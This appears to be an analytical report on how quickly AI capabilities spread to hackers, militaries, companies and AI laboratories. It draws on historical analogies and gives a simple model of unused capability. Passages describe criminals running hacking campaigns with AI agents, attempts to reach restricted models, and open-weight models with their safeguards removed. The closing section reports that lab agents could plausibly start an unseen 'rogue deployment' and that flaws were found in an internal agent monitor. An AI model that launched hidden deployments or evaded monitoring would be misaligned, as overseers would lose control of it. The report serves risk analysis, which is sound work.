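People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen. The Russian-speaking operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The Chinese-speaking group did some of its break-ins by hand. These are the most striking cases Anthropic found, so they are weak evidence about typical criminals. Anthropic also knows only about the misuse it detects on its own models.

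Other investigators have found similar attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three more campaigns, some autonomous and some only assisted by AI. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) reports that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters."

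*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, shows how quickly agents have taken over more of the work.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI carried out some of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The list counts published reports, so growing interest among journalists and security firms could explain much of the increase in the total. That interest is a weaker explanation for the rise in the share from none to 45 percent, although an attack by an AI agent is more likely to make the news than one in which the attacker used AI only to correct spelling.

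The list classifies 25 attacks as ones that AI ran on its own. But *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google called an attack it described in November 2026 the first fully automated one, so the list probably uses a looser standard. Google also found that the attackers' tools were faster but less stealthy, and that they left plenty of evidence behind.

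### How long did attackers take?

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so attackers took at most nine months to discover that it could run much of a hacking campaign and to make it do so. Lone criminals and activists began using the method within about another nine months. By comparison, Anthropic took up to a year and a half to use agents effectively. This comparison favors the attackers, because METR tested whether agents had sped up Anthropic's work as a whole, while a hacking group has to succeed against only some of its targets.

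Hacking with AI agents may be a case that Horowitz's book lacks: an innovation that spreads fast because it requires little money and little reorganization. Attackers can download the scaffolding for free, and some pay nothing for the model either. The French-speaking activist, for example, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. An attacker working alone also has no colleagues whose status depends on the old way of working.

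Quick adoption hasn't always meant skilled use. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working *zero-day exploit*, a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use it widely, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) notes that their own errors probably interfered with this plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company's discovery of the flaw may have stopped the attack.

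### Mythos Preview: a jump in ability without a matching jump in attacks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model for hacking at the time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that the company gave access only to selected organizations, through its Project Glasswing program, so they could secure their software first.

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on a combined score from about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

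Epoch found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Epoch suspects that older models could have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to look. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. If Epoch is right, part of the spike occurred because Project Glasswing led organizations to use a latent capability.

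In this case defenders used it. Up to August, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, its publicly available models of the same class. All the hacking cases in its September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Reported attacks still more than doubled in 2026, so attackers were apparently learning to get more out of ordinary models.

Skeptics point out that the release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests, did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests too easy to distinguish the two models. The lack of attacks with Mythos therefore can't show that it would have been harmless if everyone could have used it, since restricted access and safeguards may have prevented attacks.

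### How much time does restricted access buy?

Restrictions work only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed. Waiting for an *open-weight model*, one that anyone can download and run, is easier. Its developer can't monitor or ban users, and users can remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

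AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Individual tests can make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the CyberGym test, but Epoch had already judged that scores on that test were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

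Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models keep following the older trend, they will need 13 or 14 months to match it, and everyone will have a similar model by the middle of 2027. With a constant delay of six or seven months, that would have happened by about November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps of last spring.

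Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping such abilities from malicious users is no longer possible. That is probably right over a few years, but a delay of six to fourteen months is still worth having if defenders use it to fix their software.

### Why defenders are slow

Most attacks exploit flaws that the software's maker has fixed but users have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A company often has to test a patch to make sure it won't crash anything, then shut down a system to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch.

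This comparison used to take scarce experts a long time. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working exploits from each set. Each Windows exploit took less than six hours. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards.

Attackers can now do this with a model they run themselves. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Even someone who installs every update immediately would have been exposed. Real attacks are also fast. According to Digital Today, attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in under ten hours. The report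 does not say whether they had help from AI.

Defenders can respond by patching faster, but a poorly tested update can cause failures of its own. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update was meant to help customers' computers recognize new attacks, so CrowdStrike had good reason to send it to everyone quickly. The company now releases such updates in stages, which limits the damage from a bad one but makes some customers wait longer for protection.

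## Does military history fit AI, or is electricity a better guide?

Hackers and AI laboratories have learned to use AI much faster than armed forces or most companies, and no single historical precedent fits delays that differ this much. The history of weapons is a good guide to how long one organization takes to master one demanding use of AI, while the history of electricity is a better guide to how slowly AI spreads through a whole economy. Neither would have led a forecaster to expect hackers and AI laboratories to learn so fast.

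### The case for electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that political scientists compare AI with the wrong technologies. A tank or a nuclear weapon has few uses, but armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio, firing guns, driving submarines and eventually radar. Electricity's military effect was the sum of many improvements, most of them small. Part of the effect was indirect, because electric power made weapons factories more productive. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

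When a technology has this many uses, it is hard to foresee which will matter. Inventors and journalists of the time expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies, but radio mattered far more. Yet in 1904 even Bradley Fiske, who had taken the first telescope sight to sea, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever."

Ding and Dafoe also expect the largest effects to come late, because people first have to learn new skills, reorganize and invent other equipment. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with breakthroughs in training large neural networks, so if AI takes as long as electricity did, its full military effect may not arrive until around the 2050s. In early 2026 Ding still expected a slow process,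 calling it a "diffusion marathon" that takes decades (interview reposted by Climateer Invest, 2026).

### Radio and submarines in Britain and Russia

Ding and Dafoe predict that a general-purpose technology will most help armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They test this in Britain and Russia before and during the First World War by comparing electrical equipment with the submarine, which had few civilian uses.

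Russia had a weak electrical industry and made poor military use of electricity. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encode their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Yet Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, with 18 when the war began and some designs that matched the best foreign ones. If Russia's only problem had been poverty or a rigid military, it should have done badly with submarines as well as electricity.

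The comparison is clever, but two countries and two technologies can't establish a general rule, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Other explanations are also possible. Finding good crews for 18 submarines is easier than training signalers throughout an army of millions, though Ding and Dafoe could reply that needing so many trained people is what sets electricity apart. Much of the British evidence also concerns ships and codebreakers, while the most striking Russian evidence is an army's defeat. Submarines also depended on electricity themselves. Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines and lost its supplier when the war began.

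The comparison is weakest on delay. Ding and Dafoe say that submarines had a fairly quick effect, since the first modern one entered service in 1900 and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. But radio took about as long in the Royal Navy, which received its first sets in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Electricity looks much slower only if we count from the generators of the 1870s or the discovery of radio waves in 1888. Counting from the electrically driven submarines that inventors had built by the mid-1880s would also double the submarine's delay.

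One use of electricity could therefore take about as long to master as one weapon, but working through all its uses took far longer. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938, and radar became important only in the 1940s.

### Why factories took forty years

Economists know the delay best from factories. In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected them to the machines. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system in three steps:

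1. From about 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way.
3. From around 1900, a few owners put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether.

Most of the benefit came from higher output rather than energy savings. Motors that drove groups of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was usually no more than 3 percent of the cost of production. Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes. By 1901, factories were reporting that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same machines, workers and floor space.

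Yet electric motors provided only a quarter of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1909, and 78 percent in 1929. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) show that the payoff came late. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than its inputs of labor and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 points a year, and productivity growth sped up in nearly every kind of manufacturing.

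Engineers knew about the gains by 1901, so ignorance was not the main reason for the delay. David and Wright attribute most of it to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and easy investment in the 1920s helped owners build new single-story plants. Wages had also risen sharply after mass immigration ended, giving owners another reason to reorganize. A forecaster who applies the whole forty years to AI assumes that AI faces similar obstacles.

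The history of electricity partly fits AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. But a company can run AI agents on the computers it already has, so it rarely has to wait for a building to wear out, as factories did.

### Has the delay shrunk from years to months?

Kreps argued in November 2025 that AI breaks the old military pattern because armed forces now start using an AI capability within months, or even weeks, of its becoming possible. AI reaches them through official programs, exercises, unofficial use by individual units, and wartime updates. Maven's first software went from training to live operations in less than a year. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, sent out improvements within days while units were fighting.

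These examples show that armed forces can get AI to the front quickly, but not that they learn to use it well. Laser-guided bombs also reached combat quickly, long before the US Air Force used them effectively. Kreps writes that the gap between what technology allows and what doctrine has incorporated has shrunk to months, but also warns that AI is advancing faster than doctrine and training. India, for instance, deployed an AI air-defense system in 2024 before finishing the written procedures.

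Fast adoption can also be temporary. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through ordinary messaging apps such as Telegram because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram from official devices because Russia could use it to track troops and adjust missile strikes.

### What is different about AI?

**Software costs almost nothing to copy, so rivals can get a tool much sooner.** Horowitz noted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that a remotely piloted drone and one that flies itself could look identical from outside, because the difference is software. He also expected a finished algorithm to need far less computing power than its training did. That is still true of a single answer, but agents can work for hours, and heavy use of them is expensive. Rivals who copy a model also still have to learn to use it well.

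**AI improves while people are learning to use it.** This usually shortens the delay, because people can get more done just by switching models, as in METR's pilot. But it can also make old lessons useless, as happened with elaborate prompts. An armed force that spends a year testing one version may have to repeat much of the work for the next. And because each new model has new abilities, the capability overhang can stay just as wide even if people learn to use each ability sooner.

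**AI can teach its users and do some of the reorganizing**, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can explain an error, write instructions for other agents, or connect two databases. This should shorten the delay wherever people lack knowledge. It helps much less where they lack a reason to change, because an agent can't promote a drone operator or take money from another department's budget.

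People also have to learn when to distrust AI. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz describes a study with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. Brief training could therefore produce many overconfident users.

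**People can often check AI's results in minutes.** This probably shortens the delay more than anything else. The US Navy argued for years about what carriers could do because umpires had to guess the damage in exercises. A programmer can run AI-written code, and a hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked. But many military uses lack a quick test. Horowitz notes that software for detecting a nuclear attack has to learn from simulated data, as do the people who now do that job. Practice under easy conditions can also mislead. In 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* misread the ship's advanced radar system under stress and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kreps links the mistake to poor preparation for stressful conditions.

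**Companies face competition every day.** Ding and Dafoe point out that the units of an armed force share one main source of money and have no customers to lose. Competition should therefore make companies learn faster, but the evidence for this is weak. American factories competed too, but one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962. A company is under little pressure until a rival uses the new tool well enough to undercut it.

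**AI can act by itself.** This lengthens the delay, because somebody has to decide what an agent may do without permission and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Factory owners didn't have to decide this about electric motors. These decisions matter most for lethal force and very little to criminals, which helps explain why hackers moved so quickly.

Most of these differences shorten the delay, but mainly for work that one person can do on a computer and check immediately. They help much less when thousands of people have to change how they work together.

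Delays also seem to be getting shorter. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the last. An IMF article (2025) predicts, based on the experience with computers, that AI will continue this trend, although it too says that AI will require new kinds of organization. If AI does continue the trend, the 2050s are too late an estimate. Learning to use AI sooner would not necessarily speed up economic growth, though. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year through 150 years of such technologies.

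### Will AI narrow the gaps between countries?

Horowitz's 2018 article described two possible futures. If companies lead the development of AI, they will sell it abroad and copy one another, so the first country to use it will not stay ahead for long. But a few powerful countries could keep a long lead if computing power stays very expensive, or if the most important military uses are purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans toward the first future and expects short leads in most uses of AI.

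Ding and Dafoe object that an army needs more than a generator to electrify. Using a general-purpose technology well takes many engineers and suppliers, so it may strengthen countries that are already ahead. Even the US Army struggled to keep skilled electricians before the First World War, when it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month and a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal About US-China Race for AI Leadership*, Ding extends the argument to economic power, saying that countries rise by spreading such technologies across many industries rather than by being first in a few.

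Much of the disagreement is over whether "spread" refers to the models or to their use. Horowitz is right that models spread quickly, since anyone can download one that is only months behind the best. But people with equal access to models do not make equal use of them, even among OpenAI's own researchers. Horowitz also expects armed forces to need major organizational changes, which brings the two positions closer together.

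AI has clearly narrowed the gap between a skilled hacking group and a single activist. Nobody has shown publicly that it has narrowed the gap between armed forces, partly because outsiders know little about how well China uses AI. Ukraine shows that a country can lead in using a technology without making all of it, but Ukraine's drones depend on Chinese parts, much as Russia's electrical equipment depended on German parts. A strong industry at home doesn't guarantee access either, since the Pentagon fell out with the American company whose model it was using in a war.

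### Which history fits the record?

| Use of AI | Delay so far | Closest match in history |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | About 8 years from first combat trials to a large air war | New weapons in peacetime: 5–11 years once suitable equipment existed |
| American companies | At most one in five used AI in early 2026 | Factory electrification: about 40 years to the full effect |
| AI laboratories | Up to 1½ years from public coding agents to effective use | The German army's new defense, 1915–17: about 1½ years |
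| Hackers | At most 9 months to run a campaign with agents, and about 9 more to spread | No close match |

Military history is most useful as a guide to Maven. Horowitz's 2018 article predicted that Maven would be one of the easier uses to adopt, because analyzing drone video does not threaten pilots or other powerful groups, and that swarms of cheap drones that replaced crewed aircraft would meet more resistance. This ranking was right, since Maven succeeded while the Replicator drone program fell far short. But even Maven took eight years. In *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, Daniels (2022) found that neither the United States nor China had reorganized its forces around AI, and expected AI to improve existing ways of fighting over the next decade or so without overturning them. Maven's faster targeting fits that forecast well.

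Electricity is the better guide for companies. Most have added AI to a few tasks without redesigning their work, and some manufacturers lost productivity before they gained any. But AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. Motors took about 26 years from their first use in a factory to supply a quarter of the power for machinery. Nearly a fifth of American firms were using AI about three years after ChatGPT's release, or some 14 years after the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. The real difference in speed is smaller than these figures suggest, because using AI for a single task is a much lower standard than running machinery on electricity.

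The typical delays in military history and electrification do not fit AI laboratories. Armies at war are a better match, because the laboratories also get results every day, can tolerate many failures, and have managers who can change how people work. The similarity in delays is partly a coincidence, since researchers who build AI start with far more knowledge of it than German officers had of their new tactics.

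The hackers fit neither pattern, because electricity and new weapons required expensive equipment, trained groups of people, or both, while one person can download an agent and use it the same day. Ding and Dafoe's theory allows for an early success like this, since Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle and still failed to electrify its army. But the theory is hard to test because it fits both quick successes and slow general progress. Only a broad increase in military power or productivity long before the 2050s would clearly count against it.

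## Could unused capability turn into a sudden jump in risk, and can that be forecast?

Deployed risk can jump without any new model if something prompts many people at once to catch up with what existing models can do. The size of the jump depends on how much unused capability has built up and how fast people can react. The groups that react fastest, such as hackers, usually have the least to catch up on, which makes very large jumps less likely. Forecasters can roughly estimate how big a jump could be, but they have little basis for predicting when it would happen.

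### A simple model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let *C* be the most that existing AI models can do, and *U* the part of it that people use effectively. Capability grows by *g* units a month. People close a share *r* of the gap between the two each month, so use grows at this rate:

dU/dt = r(C − U)

Use therefore grows faster when the gap is wide, because people have more left to learn. New capability widens the gap by *g* units a month. The gap stops changing when it reaches *g*/*r*, because people then close it as fast as new capability widens it.

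Suppose capability grows by one unit a month, and each month people close one twenty-fourth of the gap between capability and use. The gap settles at 24 units, and use then also grows by one unit a month, two years behind capability. Anyone who tracked only use would see slow, steady growth and miss the 24 units of unused capability.

Suppose a trigger raises *r* from 1/24 to 1/3. After *t* months, the gap is 3 + 21e^(−t/3) units. It shrinks quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually settles at 3 units, down from 24.

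| Months after the trigger | Gap | Growth in use | Growth in use without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 24.2 | 6 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 32.6 | 12 |

In six months, capability grows by 6 units and the gap shrinks by about 18, so use grows by about 24. That is two years of growth at the old pace, even though models improve no faster than before. Growth in use then falls back toward one unit a month because people have used up most of the backlog.

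Faster progress in AI makes the possible jump larger. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. If *g* doubled and organizations kept learning at the same rate (*r* = 1/24), the modeled gap would grow from 24 to about 33 units within a year and eventually reach 48.

The model leaves out a great deal. AI ability is not one quantity, people can't start learning to use an ability that nobody has discovered, and harm need not rise in step with use. Different groups also need different values of *r*. A delay of 24 months is roughly right for large American firms whose staff work mostly on computers, because these firms are at least two years behind the AI laboratories. Hackers needed at most nine months to run a campaign with agents, so in the model their backlog would be only about 9 units. A trigger could make them catch up within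 weeks, but it would release less unused capability than it would at the firms.

### When organizations wait for one another

In the model, people learn at the same rate whatever others do, but real organizations often wait for others to act. A hospital may wait until other hospitals have used a tool without being sued, and a law firm may wait until its clients accept AI-drafted work. The number of others that must act before an organization follows is its *threshold*.

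The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences in thresholds can greatly change how many members of a group act. Suppose 100 firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a firm's threshold is the number of others that must adopt before it does. The first firm adopts on its own, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have adopted. If the second firm's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first firm would adopt. A subsidy that persuaded one more firm would then lead the other 98 to follow.

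The average threshold is almost the same in the two groups of firms, so forecasters who surveyed managers' attitudes could not tell that one group was about to adopt and the other was stuck.

There is some evidence of this pattern inside OpenAI. Its legal, finance and recruiting departments only began doing most of their AI work with Codex, the company's coding agent, around April 2026, but OpenAI found that they switched much faster than the departments that had gone first. They may have been waiting for colleagues to work out how to use it. But agents had also improved by April, so late starters had a better tool. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing departments that had the same model but different numbers of colleagues using it.

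### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Closest case | What changed quickly | What did not, or is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Ukraine since 2022 | Approval of a new drone fell from a year or two to as little as two weeks | A new pilot still needs about three months of training |
| Public demonstration | Anthropic's November 2025 account of a hacking campaign run with agents | By August 2026, every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated used the method | The method might have spread without the publicity |
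| Easy product | GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 | 1.7 million military personnel had tried it by September 2026 | The Pentagon has published no evidence of better results |
| Price cut | Up to $100 million in model credits from Project Glasswing | Major organizations recorded far more serious software flaws | Users still install fixes slowly |
| Released weights | The open-weight model GLM-5.3 | Anyone could build some browser exploits for about $1,000 each | No study has tied a jump in attacks to the release |

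**War** is the best-documented trigger, but mainly when a country's survival is at stake. The American war with Iran mostly led existing Maven users to use the system more heavily, and did not bring in new users any faster.

A public demonstration spreads a new capability quickly only if the audience has the means to copy it. The Battle of Cambrai in 1917 and the mock attack on the Panama Canal in 1929 both showed what a new weapon might do, but armies and navies needed years to get better equipment. A hacker who reads about an attack with AI agents can download similar tools the same day.

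The effect of price is hard to separate from other causes. Project Glasswing gave organizations free credits and a stronger model at the same time. Cheaper power encouraged factories to electrify, but so did higher wages and easier investment.

Releasing a model's weights matters most when developers have been withholding an ability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so hackers could not learn to use it, however quick they were. If anyone could download a similar model, hackers would have more unused capability than usual to learn, and could start immediately. Such a release is the most likely exception to the rule that fast learners have little to catch up on.

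A new model can also raise use abruptly by adding capability. Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices. Spending stayed at about $150 to $165 from June into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the increase came from new capability rather than from a backlog of unused capability, and some may reflect a higher price per token. Spending figures alone can't show how much each of these three factors contributed.

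### The case against a jump

A trigger rarely reaches every organization on the same day. Suppose the organizations in the model fall into twelve equal groups, and one more group responds to the trigger each month. Total use then grows by about 13 units in the first six months, instead of the 24 it would grow if they all responded at once. That is still twice the growth without a trigger, but the slower rise would be easier to prepare for.

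Averaging across many users makes a sudden jump less likely in the economy than in the harm from attacks. Average use across thousands of firms changes slowly because each firm has little effect on it. But one criminal group can do serious damage before most criminals have changed their methods, so average use is a poor measure of risk wherever a few users can cause most of the harm.

Bottlenecks can also remain after the trigger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention. Even inside a laboratory, adding agents does not remove the need for people. OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed between January and July 2026 needed at least one human intervention. In the model, such bottlenecks would make *r* rise briefly,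 then fall once people have adopted the easy uses.

Defenders learn too, so a forecast in which only attackers improve is probably wrong. After the July incident with its own agents, for example, OpenAI restored its training service with tighter restrictions. But defenders usually have more people to coordinate, which can slow them down. In the model, capability grows by one unit a month, so if attackers lag it by 3 months and defenders by 12, attackers stay 9 units ahead. If capability then grows twice as fast and both delays stay the same, the lead eventually doubles to 18 units, even though defenders are no slower than before.

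AI could be dangerous even without a sudden jump in risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through small steps. States and companies currently need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, which gives them a reason to serve human interests. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, and anyone who refuses to hand work over to AI may lose out to less reluctant competitors. This is a long argument about the future rather than a measured trend. But if it is right, monitoring only for sudden changes would miss the problem.

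### Kapoor and Patel on what sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine how quickly it has effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing could safely become faster, since they don't regard such bottlenecks as fixed. They also want society to become more resilient, because they expect very capable models to stay widely available.

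Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel's argument starts with mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, which AI has rarely supplied. An AI laboratory mostly wants changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Patel thinks many such improvements could already be made by combining known ideas. Patel's example is the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto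 Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

The main question is how closely AI research resembles a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on such problems and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is good evidence that AI cannot work as an independent scientist, but weaker evidence against Patel's argument, because a laboratory can profit from a small improvement that no reviewer would find interesting. However, testing an idea in AI research can require a large training run, which costs far more than running a proof checker, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

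The evidence from inside the laboratories lies between the two positions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life." Patel also grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

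The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Patel is mostly forecasting capability and Kapoor and colleagues are mostly forecasting its effects on society. Both could be right if AI research sped up greatly while hospitals, ministries and most companies changed at their usual pace. In the model, *g* would rise while *r* stayed low, and the backlog would grow faster than ever. This would look reassuring for a while because little would change outside the laboratories, but it would make a later trigger more dangerous.

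Nobody can yet give precise odds that unused capability will cause a sudden jump in risk. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an *intelligence explosion* before 2029 at about 20 percent, meaning a rapid acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that either probability is high enough to need a plan.

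### Forecasting ability and use separately

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, attributes some disagreements about AI to forecasters answering different questions. One forecaster may be predicting when AI will be able to do a job, another when organizations will use it for that job, and a third when society will have changed as a result.

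In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore shows how strongly wording affects answers, and doesn't forecast how long it will take to put AI to work.

To anticipate a jump, a forecaster needs at least two numbers: how much models can do with good methods, and how much a particular group does with them. Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing in advance which observations should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. Work that Claude leads under human supervision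 may not count as automated, but the whole change could have happened between two yearly reviews.

### Leaving a margin in safety tests

A safety test has to allow for methods that people will discover after it ends. The allowance may need to be large. In AISI's hacking tests, a bigger token budget increased the length of tasks that leading models could complete from two hours to 14. If a rule had required extra safeguards at eight hours, a tester using the smaller budget would have cleared these models without them, even though the models would have passed the threshold with the larger budget.

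The margin should vary by ability, because extra tokens help much more with some tasks than with others. It should be widest where an agent can check its own work. It should also depend on how long a model will stay in use. A developer can restrict a model on its own servers when someone finds a dangerous new way to use it, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Testers should also retest old models when scaffolds improve or tokens become cheaper, because old models are often what attackers have. A long run on one of AISI's tasks costs roughly $10, so retesting a few widely used models would cost little compared with training a new one.

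A lack of reported misuse is no substitute for testing what a model can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of reports is less convincing because people had had only about three months to discover what the model could do.

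### Watching the heaviest users

The heaviest users can give a few months' warning of what typical users will do. At the start of summer 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers used around $1,000 worth of agents a day, according to Patel. The median researcher passed that level between mid-August and October, about three to five months later. By then the top tenth had moved much further ahead.

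These users are an imperfect guide to everybody else because they work on code, don't pay for the agents and have colleagues who built them. A forecaster should look for heavy users in the group that matters, such as the first hospital to let agents order tests or the first criminal gang to run several campaigns at once. Some of these early users will be enthusiasts whom nobody copies, as the Army's Apache and Shadow squadrons were.

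### Risk from use inside laboratories

Laboratories use their strongest models before the public can, so deployed risk can rise before any release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first outside assessment of the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on its own without people knowing.

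Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems.

The amount of AI use to monitor has also grown quickly. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many hours as the researchers. OpenAI measured running time, which Fortune (2026) described as more than three days of research output for every day of human work, although an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Running time may be the better measure for monitoring, because an agent that produces nothing useful can still do damage.

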